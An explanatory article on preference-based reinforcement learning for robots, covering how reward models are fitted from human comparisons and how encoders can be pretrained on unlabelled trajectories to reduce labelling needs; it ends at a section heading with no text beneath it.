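# Learning Trajectory Representations Without Preference Labels for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning

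## How do robots learn from human judgements, and why are the labels a bottleneck?

Preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) trains a robot, or any other program that acts, from people's judgements of its behaviour. A person watches short recordings and marks which one is better, or whether a single one is good or bad. Software fits a scoring function to those marks, and a learning algorithm then searches for behaviour that scores highly. The method suits tasks that people can judge by watching but cannot easily write down as a formula or demonstrate themselves. The judgements are the bottleneck because a person has to watch and label the recordings. Unlabelled recordings are easier to collect because a robot produces them whenever it moves, and several research groups now use them to train part of the scoring function.

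Suppose a four-legged robot has to learn to walk across a room. Its *state* at any instant is a list of numbers, such as joint angles, speeds and the tilt of the body. Its *action* is the set of torques that the motors apply next. A *policy* is the rule, usually a neural network, that turns a state into an action. A *reward* is a numerical score for each state-action pair, and reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize the total reward over time. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of states and actions. A *segment* is a short piece of a trajectory, often 50 steps, which a person typically watches as a clip of a second or two.

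Someone has to supply the reward used to train a robot. If an engineer rewards forward speed, training might produce a robot that drags itself along on its chest. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021) report a milder case in *PEBBLE*, where a simulated two-legged walker reached the maximum score on a standard hand-written reward while walking on one leg. When they replaced that reward with 200 human comparisons, the walker learned to use both legs.

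### From a judgement to a score

A preference label is one such judgement. The reward model is the network that has to explain the labels: it gives every state-action pair a score $\hat r(s,a)$, and the score of a segment is the sum over its steps. To connect scores with choices, most PbRL work uses a model that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. For two segments A and B with summed scores $R(A)$ and $R(B)$, the chance that a person prefers A is

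$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{R(A)}}{e^{R(A)} + e^{R(B)}}.$$

Suppose the reward model gives segment A, a steady walk, a total of 3, and segment B, a stumble, a total of 2. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$ and $e^2 \approx 7.4$, the predicted chance that the person picks A is 20.1/(20.1 + 7.4), or about 73%. If the totals were equal, the chance would be 50%.

Training compares that prediction with the answer the person gave. The cross-entropy loss is

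$$L = -\big[\,y \log P(A \succ B) + (1-y)\log P(B \succ A)\,\big],$$

summed over all comparisons, with $y = 1$ if the person chose A, 0 if they chose B, and ½ for a tie. If the person chose A, the loss in the example is $-\log 0.73 \approx 0.31$. If they chose B, it is $-\log 0.27 \approx 1.31$. The pull on the scores differs too. It equals the probability that the model had given to the other answer: 0.27 when the person agrees with the model and 0.73 when the person disagrees. So a slip of the finger on a pair that the model already ranks correctly moves the scores about 2.7 times as hard as a correct answer would.

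This model's predictions depend only on the difference between the segments' total scores. Adding the same amount to every step's score changes no prediction, so the labels cannot determine where zero should be on the scale. Each label also covers a whole segment, so it doesn't identify the three steps out of 50 in which the robot stumbled.

A good/bad label needs only one segment. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics*, average the step scores to get $\bar R$ and set

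$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\bar R}},$$

then train with the same kind of cross-entropy loss. A mean score of 1 gives a 73% chance of "good", the same figure as before, because the Bradley–Terry formula is this curve applied to the difference $R(A)-R(B)$. Zero now has a meaning, since it marks the point where "good" and "bad" are equally likely. The price is that each answer depends on a private standard of what is good enough. When Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, weighed up forms of feedback, they found that people gave consistent comparisons far more easily than consistent absolute scores. A good/bad answer is much coarser than a numerical score, so the worry carries over only in part.

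### The training loop, online and offline

The 2017 paper by Christiano and colleagues set the pattern for PbRL with deep neural networks. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The policy acted in a simulator, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm updated it to raise the reward model's scores.
2. Software picked pairs of segments from the resulting trajectories and sent them to a person.
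3. The reward model trained on all the answers collected so far, and its new scores went back to the policy.

Christiano and colleagues trained several reward models and picked the pairs of segments on which the models disagreed most. With about 700 comparisons, the policies performed nearly as well as ones trained on the true reward in all eight of their simulated robot tasks. They also taught a one-legged hopper to do backflips, a task with no ready-made reward, using 900 comparisons that took a person less than an hour.

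Four years later, PEBBLE made this loop more efficient. Whenever the reward model changes, the scores on old experience go out of date. Earlier methods discarded that experience, but Lee and colleagues kept it and rescored all of it after each change. They also had the robot explore before anyone compared clips, because an untrained four-legged robot only twitches, and a person has little basis for choosing between two clips of twitching. During this phase, the policy receives an artificial reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The reward is the logarithm of the distance between the current state and its k-th nearest neighbour among the states already visited. After this phase, the robot shows a range of movements worth comparing. With 1,400 comparisons from a program standing in for a person, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward in three locomotion tasks. A reimplementation of the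 2017 method, given at least as many comparisons, fell short of its own true-reward counterpart.

*PEBBLE* calls this opening phase "unsupervised pre-training", which can be confusing because the phase trains a policy to explore and leaves the reward model untrained. The reward model still has random weights when the first labels arrive, but the labeller gets better footage to judge. Pretraining an encoder, which the following sections cover, changes the reward model itself, and a method can do both.

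In these *online* methods, the robot keeps moving while it learns, and the person has to stay available. *Offline* methods start from a fixed store of recordings. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) replay segments from the store, ask for comparisons, fit a reward model, and then train a policy on the same recordings, using the model's scores as rewards. The robot doesn't have to try anything out while it learns, which avoids the wear and danger of early trial and error. The recordings also don't have to contain the desired behaviour. Using recordings of a simulated point robot travelling between random places in a maze, Shin and colleagues trained a policy that circled the maze anticlockwise indefinitely, although no recording contained a complete lap.

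The offline version is difficult because the reward model has to score every step in the stored data, and people have judged only a small part of it. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (Yang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) identifies overfitting as the usual result when labels are few, with the model fitting the judged segments but generalising badly to the rest.

### Cost, error and thin coverage

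The time and money needed to collect labels for a single task look modest. In the 2017 experiments, contractors took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and a full run needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels cost about $36 in labour at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for computing, and concluded that further savings on labels were already bringing diminishing returns. This is a fair objection to calling labels a bottleneck, and it holds up well for a single training run on one task with one set of preferences.

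Labelling becomes a bottleneck as the number of comparisons, users or tasks grows. At four seconds each, 1,000 comparisons take a little over an hour. Thirty users who each want the robot to walk differently would need 33 hours between them, and a new task would require new labels. In online training, the labeller also has to be available while the robot learns. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) taught a small drone to fly continuous vertical loops from one person's judgements. The annotator saw 1,064 pairs and gave 1,000 usable answers, and training and labelling together took 4 hours 43 minutes. That is feasible for a research laboratory but not for the owner of a household robot.

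Wrong labels are a separate problem, because they take as much effort to collect as right ones and push the scores in the wrong direction. Christiano and colleagues allowed for such errors by assuming in their model that 10% of answers are coin flips. The predicted probability of either answer therefore never drops below 5%, which limits the damage a single absurd answer can do.

Human error rates are hard to measure because someone has to decide which answers are right. Yang and colleagues checked human labels for two versions of a task in which a simulated hand manipulates a pen, and found that 60% and 55% of them contradicted the task's programmed reward. Careless guessing would produce a rate of about 50%, so unless the excess is due to sampling, the labellers were using different criteria from the reward. In the drone study, the annotator agreed with a hand-written reward in only 60.7%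 of comparisons, excluding ties, despite having written that reward. Yet the policy trained on those labels flew the loops on a real drone. Some of what the literature counts as label noise is therefore probably a fault in the reward used to check the labels.

People do make real labelling mistakes, and these are unlikely to be spread evenly. Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026), in *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that people make the most mistakes when two segments look alike or when the detail that distinguishes them is hard to see. They simulated such mistakes and tested a method designed to detect and discard random ones. Its performance dropped sharply in some settings, and methods without such a filter did better in most. Filtering works when errors are recognizable, but an error that follows from how the segments look is much easier to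 confuse with a preference.

Even a large set of correct labels can cover too few situations. In one test, Christiano and colleagues gathered all the labels at the start of training instead of throughout. The results were poor because the policy moved on to behaviour that the labels did not cover. In the video game Pong, it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on endlessly. Uneven labelling can cause a similar problem. When contractors answered in bursts, their labels could cluster in a narrow range of situations, which Christiano and colleagues gave as one reason for the weaker results with human labels on some games.

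The recordings can also cover too little behaviour. In a simulated maze that Yang and colleagues used, most of the recorded steps were near the starting corner at the top left, and their method performed poorly on the goal at the bottom right. This is a shortage of *state-action coverage*, which is how much of the possible behaviour appears in the unlabelled data. *Preference coverage* is how many of the possible differences in behaviour the judged comparisons test. For example, a robot may have thousands of recorded left turns but no judged comparison that involves turning.

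Fixing one of these problems can make another worse. For example, asking people only about pairs on which the reward models disagree reduces the number of labels needed, but those pairs are often close calls, where Li and colleagues expect people to make mistakes.

### Simulated labellers and simulated robots

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) notes that most robotics research on human preferences takes its labels from a known reward function because human labels cost too much. A program called a scripted labeller looks up the true reward, which the reward model never receives, and answers accordingly. In *B-Pref*, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) defined six scripted labellers, and later papers have used the set widely.

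| Scripted labeller | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | It always picks the segment with the higher total of true reward. |
| Stochastic | It draws its answer from the Bradley–Terry formula, so totals of 3 and 2 give the better segment 73% of the time. |
| Myopic | It gives each earlier step 0.9 times the weight of the next, so the last ten steps of a 50-step segment carry about 65% of the weight. |
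| Mistake | It answers like the oracle and then flips the answer with a probability of 10%. |
| Skip | It discards the pair when neither segment's total reaches a threshold. |
| Equal | It returns a tie when the two totals differ by less than a threshold. |

PEBBLE and the reimplemented 2017 method both learned fairly well with the oracle, skip and equal labellers. They often did badly with the stochastic and mistake labellers, even though the mistake labeller is wrong only one time in ten. Kim and colleagues adapted the error types to good/bad labels. For example, instead of a tie between two segments, any segment close to the line between good and bad gets a half-and-half label.

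Three families of simulated tasks recur in the experiments. The DeepMind Control Suite has locomotion tasks for simulated bodies such as a two-legged walker, a running "cheetah" and a four-legged robot like the one in the example above. In Meta-World, a robot arm handles objects, for instance by pressing a button or sweeping something into a hole. D4RL is a collection of recorded trajectories for offline learning, including some from random, middling and expert policies for several simulated walking and running bodies.

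Results usually come as a *normalised return*. The return is the total true reward that a policy collects, and

$$\text{normalised return} = \frac{\text{average return of the policy trained from preferences}}{\text{average return of a policy trained on the true reward}}.$$

A value of 1 means that learning from labels did not reduce performance, and values above 1 do occur. Papers compute the ratio in different ways. Lee and colleagues report it once training has settled, and for Meta-World they use the task success rate instead. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) averages the ratio over all of training, so a policy that learns sooner scores higher even if it ends up no better.

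When Shin and colleagues replaced the true rewards in many standard offline datasets with zeros or a constant, the trained policies did about as well as before, and sometimes better. On such data, a good policy is no evidence of a good reward model, because the policy's performance depends mostly on the quality of the recordings. The reward did matter in datasets that mixed very different behaviour or several tasks. The D4RL experiments of Kim and colleagues blend random, middling and expert recordings, so they at least have the mix of behaviour needed to test a reward model.

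### Splitting the reward model in two

A reward model can be written as two functions in sequence,

$$\hat r(s,a) = h\big(f(s,a)\big).$$

The *encoder* $f$ turns the raw state and action into a list of features, and the *reward head* $h$ turns those features into a score. For the walking robot, useful features might measure whether the body is level or how regular the gait is. No one specifies the features by hand, and the ones a trained network learns are seldom so easy to name. Given the features, the head only has to learn how much each one counts.

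The two parts can differ greatly in size. The encoder that Kim and colleagues use has roughly 100,000 adjustable weights and outputs 128 features. A head that takes a weighted sum of 128 features, the kind that Metcalf and colleagues use, would have 129 weights. In the usual form of PbRL, a few hundred or a few thousand labels must train both parts together. The reward model does not use the robot's unlabelled recordings, and in the 2017 experiments people gave feedback on less than 1% of the robot's interactions with its surroundings.

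Only the head needs information about what people like. Unlabelled trajectories already contain plenty of information about the robot, such as whether its body is level and how a given torque will move it in the next instant. The proposal is therefore to train the encoder on those trajectories to predict something in the recordings themselves, such as the next state, and to keep the labels for the head. Metcalf and colleagues alternate between the two kinds of training while the robot learns, so labels still affect the encoder. Kim and colleagues first train the encoder on all users' pooled recordings, without labels, and then freeze it so that no label, correct or not, can change the features.

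## How can an encoder be trained on trajectories that nobody has judged?

An encoder can learn from unlabeled trajectories as part of a network that predicts a hidden part of each trajectory from the rest. The hidden part serves as the training target in place of a human label. The encoder's features come to hold the information that helps with this prediction, so the choice of what to hide largely determines what a reward head can later score.

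*Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences* (Brown and Niekum, 2019) suggested four such training tasks, or *objectives*, for the encoder of a reward model. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) combined all four in Bayesian REX, a method that learns to play Atari video games. The first four rows of this table list these objectives, and the last two list objectives that robotics researchers also use.

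| Objective | What the network receives | What it predicts | Usual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward dynamics | Features of the current state and action | The next state, or the change in state | Squared error |
| Inverse dynamics | Features of two consecutive states | The action between them | Squared error for torques, cross-entropy for button presses |
| Temporal distance | Features of two states from one trajectory | The number of steps between them | Squared error |
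| Variational autoencoder | Features of one state | The same state | Reconstruction error plus a penalty on the features |
| Masked prediction | A trajectory with gaps | The missing entries, or their features | Error on the gaps only |
| Latent self-prediction | Features of the current state and action | The features of a later state | Negative cosine similarity, or a contrastive loss |

The four-legged robot can illustrate how the objectives differ if it also has a sensor that reads the colour of the floor under its feet. Its user wants a level torso, low energy use and no walking on the white rug. The state includes torso tilt and floor colour, though in this example floor colour doesn't affect how the robot moves. Energy use depends on both the state and the action, because the energy used in a step is roughly each motor's torque times the speed of its joint.

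### Forward and inverse dynamics

In forward dynamics, the encoder $f$ receives the current state and action, and a second network $g$ predicts the next state from the features:

$$L_{\text{fwd}} = \big\lVert g\big(f(s_t,a_t)\big) - s_{t+1} \big\rVert^2 .$$

A leaning torso falls further unless the legs correct it, so the features have to contain the tilt. They also have to contain the torques, which change the joint speeds. The features therefore include both torque and joint speed, but they may not include the product of the two, which gives energy use. A head that takes a weighted sum of features cannot multiply two of them, so it could miss energy use even though the encoder has kept the information needed to compute it. A head with a hidden layer could recover energy use, but it would have more weights to fit from the labels.

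Whether the encoder keeps floor colour depends on its exact prediction target. The robot usually stands on the same colour from one step to the next, so an encoder that predicts the next state needs the current colour. Kim and colleagues instead predict the change in state, $s_{t+1}-s_t$. For colour, that change is zero at nearly every step, so an encoder that ignores colour loses almost no accuracy. They call their encoder self-predictive, but its target comes straight from the recording, so it counts as forward dynamics in the table.

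Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021) proved in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?* that features which predict their own future as well as possible, given the action, keep enough information to find the best policy for any reward that depends on the state. However, these features keep all predictable information, including what is irrelevant to the task. The proof depends on including the action. In one of their tests, a gripper had to be open to catch falling fruit, and the current action alone decided whether it would be open next. Features trained without actions let them tell an open gripper from a closed one only about as well as by guessing.

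Even a good forward model can discard information that varies randomly and independently at each step. On a floor of mixed tiles, for example, the current tile's colour might not help predict the next one, so the model could drop it without predicting any worse. The user would still object to the white tiles, but without colour in the features, a reward model could not distinguish those objections from labelling errors.

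Inverse dynamics reverses the question. The encoder processes two consecutive states separately, and a network $h$ predicts the action that led from one to the other:

$$L_{\text{inv}} = \big\lVert h\big(f(s_t), f(s_{t+1})\big) - a_t \big\rVert^2 .$$

The encoder must not receive the action here, or it could copy the action into its features. The features keep the information needed to infer the torques, including joint positions and speeds, and tilt to the extent that it changes the load on the legs. Floor colour reveals nothing about torque, so the encoder can drop it. Energy use depends on torque, which can be inferred from two feature vectors together but not necessarily from either alone. A reward head that scores one state at a time may therefore be unable to account for energy use.

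Two experiments support this. Rakelly and colleagues trained encoders on 50,000 random moves in a game where a paddle catches fruit. The paddle's movements do not affect the fruit, and features from inverse dynamics recorded the fruit's position poorly. Policies trained on those features learned more slowly and scored lower in the end. Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf (2026), in *Sensorimotor World Models*, trained an encoder with forward and inverse losses together on pictures of moving dots. When the actions controlled one dot and another drifted at random, nearly all the variation in the 64 features lay along two directions, which matched the controlled dot's two coordinates, so the features recorded almost nothing about the drifting dot.

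Ivashkov and colleagues count this as an advantage, and it often is for a robot that only has to plan its own movements. But whether floor colour is a distraction depends on the user, and unlabelled recordings don't contain that information.

### Temporal distance and reconstruction

A temporal-distance objective takes two states from the same trajectory and predicts how many steps lie between them. The most useful features for this prediction change steadily over time, such as the distance walked or the charge left in a battery. Torso tilt is a poor guide to elapsed time because it swings back with every stride, and floor colour helps only if the route crosses the colours in a regular order. Torque at one instant is also a poor guide, so the features are not guaranteed to capture any of the user's three wishes. The objective suits tasks with a beginning and an end better than steady walking.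 In the game Breakout, Brown and colleagues saw many features drift and change sign as play went on, in effect measuring elapsed time.

Reconstruction asks for the state itself. An *autoencoder* squeezes a state into a few features, and a decoder rebuilds the state from them. In the *variational* kind, the encoder produces a mean and a spread for each feature, and the decoder works from a random draw. The loss is

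$$L_{\text{VAE}} = \text{reconstruction error} + D_{\text{KL}}\big(q(z\mid s)\,\Vert\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big),$$

where $q(z\mid s)$ is the distribution of the features $z$ for state $s$. The second term is a penalty that grows as this distribution moves away from a standard bell curve. Storing information in a feature therefore has a cost, and it pays only if the rebuilt state improves by more.

Reconstruction favours whatever takes up a large part of the input. If the robot's state is a camera image in which the floor fills a third of the frame, the encoding will almost certainly preserve the floor's colour. It may lose a two-degree tilt, which shifts only a few pixels. It cannot capture energy use if the autoencoder receives states without actions, as in Bayesian REX. When Brown and colleagues decoded features from the game Space Invaders, the images tracked the enemy ships but seemed to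 ignore the player's own ship, which is small but very important. They suspected that the features still held its position because the inverse-dynamics loss depends on it.

One remedy is to reconstruct only the information that might get lost. *Enhancing Tactile-based Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Control* (2025) describes how networks for robots with touch sensors tend to rely on the steadier body-position readings and make little use of touch. It adds a decoder that reconstructs only the touch signal. A decoder for floor colour would work the same way, but someone would have to know beforehand that colour mattered.

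### Masked prediction

Masked prediction blanks out random entries in a trajectory and trains a network to fill them in. The network is usually a *transformer*, in which the representation of each step can draw on every other step the network receives. Predicting a missing next state is a forward-dynamics problem, and predicting a missing action between two known states is an inverse-dynamics problem. Because the gaps are random, a single encoder has to handle both. *Learning to Move Before Learning to Do* (2026) lists MaskDP, an earlier method of this type, among those that learn dynamics without explicitly predicting the next state. Our robot's encoder would need to keep tilt and torque. It would also need to keep floor colour, because a missing colour is best predicted from a visible step next to the gap.

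That argument holds when the network fills in the raw data. The result changes when the network instead predicts the *features* of the missing part, as in the video method V-JEPA. *Reconstruction vs. Prediction Pre-Training of Discrete Video Representations for Continuous Control* (Kosova and Croce, 2026) compared this kind of masked prediction with an autoencoder on videos of a simulated two-legged walker. Both encoders had the same design and about 4.9 million weights, and trained on the same 300,000 eight-frame clips. The autoencoder minimised the error in the rebuilt pixels, while the predictive encoder received clips with about half the picture missing and minimised the error in the missing features.

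Kosova and Croce then froze both encoders and fitted weighted sums of the features to 24 physical quantities, including body orientation, height and speed. On average, the autoencoder's features explained 78% of the variation in those quantities, and the predictive encoder's explained 47%. The autoencoder's features also explained more of the variation in the walker's actions, 44% against 23%. But the predictive encoder's features changed less when noise corrupted the image. When a further network predicted 47 steps ahead from its own earlier predictions, its errors grew by a factor of 6.5 on average with the predictive encoder and 8.0 with the autoencoder.

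The autoencoder's result is probably more relevant to a reward model. A reward head scores steps the robot has already taken, so the tilt at that moment matters more than a stable forecast, and many reward heads are weighted sums like the ones in this test. However, the evidence comes from one simulated body and fairly small encoders. Hiding about 90% of the picture, as is usual, also made training unstable, probably because the walker fills so little of the frame that the mask often covered most of its body.

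### Latent self-prediction and representation collapse

Latent self-prediction also uses features as the target, but the features of a later state. "Latent" refers to the feature space. Schwarzer, Anand and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Self-Predictive Representations*, introduced the original method, SPR, for Atari games with a known score. It works in four steps:

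1. An online encoder turns the current state into features.
2. A transition model takes those features and the action and predicts the next features. It repeats this with the following actions, up to five steps ahead.
3. A target encoder turns the states that actually followed into target features. Its weights are a moving average of the online encoder's weights.
4. Small additional networks map predictions and targets into a smaller space, where the loss compares them.

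The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. With $\hat y$ for a prediction and $y$ for its target,

$$L_{\text{SPR}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{5}\cos\big(\hat y_{t+k},\,y_{t+k}\big).$$

Metcalf and colleagues adapted the idea to reward models. Their encoder turns a state and an action into one joint feature vector, and a deliberately simple network, such as a single linear layer, predicts the features of the next state from that vector. Because this network is so simple, the joint features must already contain the information about what happens next, and the reward head can use it.

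An encoder that predicts raw data pays for every predictable quantity it leaves out. In latent self-prediction, it can leave floor colour out of the prediction and the target alike, and the loss does not rise. The same goes for tilt, and for everything else at once. Suppose the encoder outputs the vector (1, 0) for every state:

- Every target is then (1, 0).
- The transition model can ignore the action and always predict (1, 0).
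- The cosine similarity is 1, so the loss at each step is −1, the lowest value it can take. With squared error the loss would be 0, also the minimum.

This is called *representation collapse*. The features no longer contain any information about the robot, so a reward head gives every step the same score and predicts that each segment has a 50% chance of being preferred in every comparison.

Chen and He (2020) observed networks finding this solution in *Exploring Simple Siamese Representation Learning*. Their method, SimSiam, trains an image encoder to match two distorted copies of the same picture, using a cosine loss like the one above. When they let training adjust both sides of the comparison, the loss quickly reached −1 and the outputs became constant. A classifier built on the features was right 0.1% of the time, which is chance level for 1,000 categories. Adding only a *stop-gradient*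 raised accuracy to 67.7%.

A stop-gradient treats the target as a fixed number while the software works out how to adjust the weights:

$$L_{\text{SS}} = -\cos\big(\hat y_{t+1},\,\mathrm{sg}(y_{t+1})\big).$$

Holding the target fixed changes the path that training takes, but the loss has the same value as before and a constant encoder still minimises it. With squared error and a linear predictor, halving all the features cuts the loss to a quarter, so if training can move both the prediction and the target, shrinking the features always reduces the loss. When the target is fixed, the encoder can reduce the loss only by moving its prediction closer to the target.

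Tang, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Self-Predictive Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, turned this intuition into a proof for a simplified case. Let a table $\Phi$ list the features of each state, and let $P$ be a linear predictor that is always the best one for the current features. If $z$ is the feature vector of a state and $e$ the prediction error, the best predictor leaves an error that is uncorrelated with the features, as in any least-squares fit:

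$$\mathbb E\big[z\,e^\top\big]=0 .$$

With a stop-gradient, the update to $\Phi$ is proportional to $\mathbb E[x\,e^\top]P^\top$, where $x$ marks the robot's state and $z=\Phi^\top x$. Multiplying the update by $\Phi^\top$ gives $\mathbb E[z\,e^\top]P^\top$, which is zero, so $\Phi^\top\Phi$ never changes during training. This matrix contains the features' lengths and the angles between them, so the features can rotate together but cannot shrink to nothing or merge. In simulations on 100 random problems, features began to merge when Tang and colleagues removed the stop-gradient or added noise to the predictor.

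The theory also suggests which information the features keep. When transitions are symmetric, meaning that a move from one state to another is as likely as the reverse, the features tend towards the quantities that persist most strongly from one step to the next. For example, if the robot crosses between two equally common floor colours with a 2% chance at each step, the correlation between the colour at one step and the next is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. This is close to the maximum of 1, so the features would have a good chance of including colour.

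Real encoders are neural networks with imperfect predictors. *A Unifying Framework for Action-Conditional Self-Predictive Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which extends this theory, calls its assumptions "quite strong and impractical". Experiments do support the role of the stop-gradient. *A Minimal Model of Representation Collapse* (2026) reports that, in small image classifiers, a distance-based indicator of collapse kept falling towards zero without a stop-gradient and levelled off with one. But a stop-gradient does not always prevent collapse, since Metcalf and colleagues' cosine version collapsed on two robot-arm tasks despite having one.

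The encoder in the original SPR also learned from the game score, which Schwarzer and colleagues think discouraged collapse. An encoder trained only on unlabelled trajectories has no such signal. Even with the game score, removing SPR's target encoder and stop-gradient cut the median score from 0.415 to 0.278, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human player scores 1. The same agent scored 0.346 without any self-prediction, so self-prediction without those two components was worse than no self-prediction.

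Other losses can take over that role. A constant encoder fails at inverse dynamics because it can do no better than predict the average action every time, which gives a loss equal to the variance of the actions. Ivashkov and colleagues point out that any lower loss proves that the features contain some information. This rules out full collapse but does not restore information about floor colour. *Train Robots in a JIF* (2025) combines inverse and forward prediction with a separate teacher encoder and a term that discourages features from duplicating one another.

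### Negatives and the contrastive loss

A *contrastive* loss prevents the constant solution by giving it a high loss. The network no longer only has to match its prediction to the right target. It has to pick that target out from a group that also contains wrong ones, called *negatives*. Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, gave the standard version its name, NT-Xent, short for normalized temperature-scaled cross-entropy. For a prediction $\hat y_i$ and $N$ candidate next states, a simple form is

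$$L_{\text{C}} = -\log\frac{\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_i,y_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}\exp\big(\cos(\hat y_i,y_k)/\tau\big)} .$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how sharply the loss separates close candidates. The negatives are usually the other examples in the same training batch, so they don't have to be collected separately.

Suppose there are 256 candidates and $\tau = 0.1$. A constant encoder gives every candidate a similarity of 1, so the fraction is 1/256 and the loss is $\log 256 \approx 5.5$, the same as for random guessing. If the features instead give the true next state a similarity of 1 and all the others 0, the loss falls to about 0.01. The encoder can reach this lower loss only by making states distinguishable.

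An encoder can tell trajectories apart without using every difference between them. Chen and colleagues noticed that two crops of one photograph usually share the same mix of colours, so a network can match them by colour alone and learn little about shape. They added random colour changes to training to block this shortcut, and their classifiers improved. For the robot, whether the features keep colour depends on the negatives. If the negatives come from rooms with different floors, colour is an easy way to rule them out, so the features will keep it and may capture tilt less well. If they all come from the same floor, colour doesn't help and may disappear from the features. Random colour changes would also remove colour, which the user of our robot cares about.

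When the task is walking, negatives can also be wrong. Two moments exactly one stride apart may be almost identical, and a user would judge them alike, but the loss still pushes their features apart if both land in the same batch. In the Atari experiments, Schwarzer and colleagues found that SPR did better than every contrastive variant they tried, although they also had the game score to help prevent collapse.

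### Scoring single steps or whole segments

Most of the encoders so far produce features for one state or one state-action pair. To score a segment, a reward model can add up or average the scores of its steps, while Brown and colleagues sum the features instead. With a head that takes a weighted sum, it makes no difference whether the features or the scores are added up:

$$\sum_{t} w^\top f(s_t,a_t) = w^\top \sum_{t} f(s_t,a_t).$$

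An average differs from a sum only by a constant factor if all segments have the same length. When lengths differ, a sum favors the longer segment if the scores are positive.

This works well for the three wishes so far, because total energy use, time spent on the rug and total tilt are all sums over steps. Suppose the user also wants a regular gait. In one 50-step segment, a foot lands at steps 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50. In another, it lands at steps 3, 8, 29, 33 and 50. Both segments contain five landings, and each landing may look normal by itself. Adding up the steps discards their order, so if the individual steps match, the two segments get the same score no matter how good the encoder is. In practice, an uneven gait often leaves traces in single steps, such as an unusual joint speed, and a step-level model can learn from those, though it would then be scoring a symptom of the irregularity.

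The simplest way to preserve the order of the steps is to concatenate their features. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) compares a method that does this with one that sums them. With 128 features per step and 50 steps, the head receives 128 inputs from a sum and 6,400 from concatenation. The extra weights would have to be learned from the labels.

A segment-level encoder is meant to do this compression without labels. It receives the whole segment and returns one vector. A transformer can compare the landing at step 20 with those at steps 10 and 30 to represent how even the intervals are. Preference Transformer, which Kim and colleagues name as an alternative to their own step-by-step design, is a reward model that can make such comparisons. A *trajectory autoencoder* compresses the segment into a short vector from which a decoder must rebuild every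 step. The vector must record when each foot landed in an irregular walk, but only a starting point and an interval in a regular one. It should therefore contain information about how regular the walk is, but not necessarily as a single feature that a simple head can weigh.

Contrastive training also works on whole segments. For time series in general, *Learning by Shifting* (2026) cuts two windows that overlap by half from the same recording and trains the encoder to match them, with windows from other recordings as negatives. For our robot, a steady gait would be steady in both windows, so regularity would help the encoder match them, and so would floor colour.

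*Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats each segment as a video clip and uses an encoder already trained on large collections of videos of people, so the encoder needs no training on the robot's own recordings. It can pick up gait, tilt and floor colour, but a camera does not record torque, so two clips that look the same can differ in energy use.

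An encoder that is given a whole clip may still produce features that each describe only a few frames. Kosova and Croce encoded the same two frames after different preceding frames and measured how much the features changed, relative to the usual change from one pair of frames to the next. The ratio was between 0.8 and 0.9 for the predictive encoder in the cases they report in full. It was about 0.1 or less for the autoencoder, which means that the autoencoder described each pair almost independently of the frames before it. Their autoencoder keeps separate features for each pair, so one that compresses the clip into a single vector might behave differently. Still, an autoencoder that records tilt better than a predictive encoder could be the worse choice for gait.

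Segment-level encoders have two drawbacks. A set of 100,000 recorded steps contains 100,000 state-action pairs but only 2,000 non-overlapping segments of 50 steps, and overlapping segments mostly repeat the same data. In addition, a single score for a whole segment does not provide the reward that reinforcement learning needs at every step.

A compromise is to score each step together with a short history. *Pretraining in Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning for Locomotion* (2025) trains an inverse-dynamics model on a series of past readings and actions because the terrain and which feet are touching the ground cannot be inferred from a single set of body readings. In Bayesian REX, each state is a stack of four consecutive frames. Four frames are too few to judge a gait, but a history of two or three strides could be enough to detect an uneven one, and every step would still get a score. The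 policy would then need the same history as input, since otherwise its reward would depend on events it could not observe.

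## Why could pretraining reduce the number of labels and the harm from wrong ones?

Freezing a pretrained encoder makes preference learning a much smaller problem, because labels are then needed only to determine how much each feature counts. Statisticians understand this problem well, and their results support the idea that good features reduce the number of labels needed. However, some errors and gaps can't be fixed with any amount of unlabelled data.

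### Preference learning as logistic regression

Suppose the reward head takes a weighted sum, so that each step scores $w^\top f(s,a)$ for some list of weights $w$. Let $F(A)$ be the sum of the features over segment A, and let $x = F(A)-F(B)$ be the difference between the two segments of a labelled pair. The Bradley–Terry formula becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w^\top x}} .$$

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with the feature difference as its input. For good/bad labels, the input is the single segment's average feature vector. The cross-entropy loss is convex in $w$, so training cannot get stuck at weights that are only locally the best. Yang and colleagues note that this holds only while the encoder is frozen. If training on the labels also changes the encoder, the loss can have many separate low points, some much worse than others.

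### How the error depends on the labels

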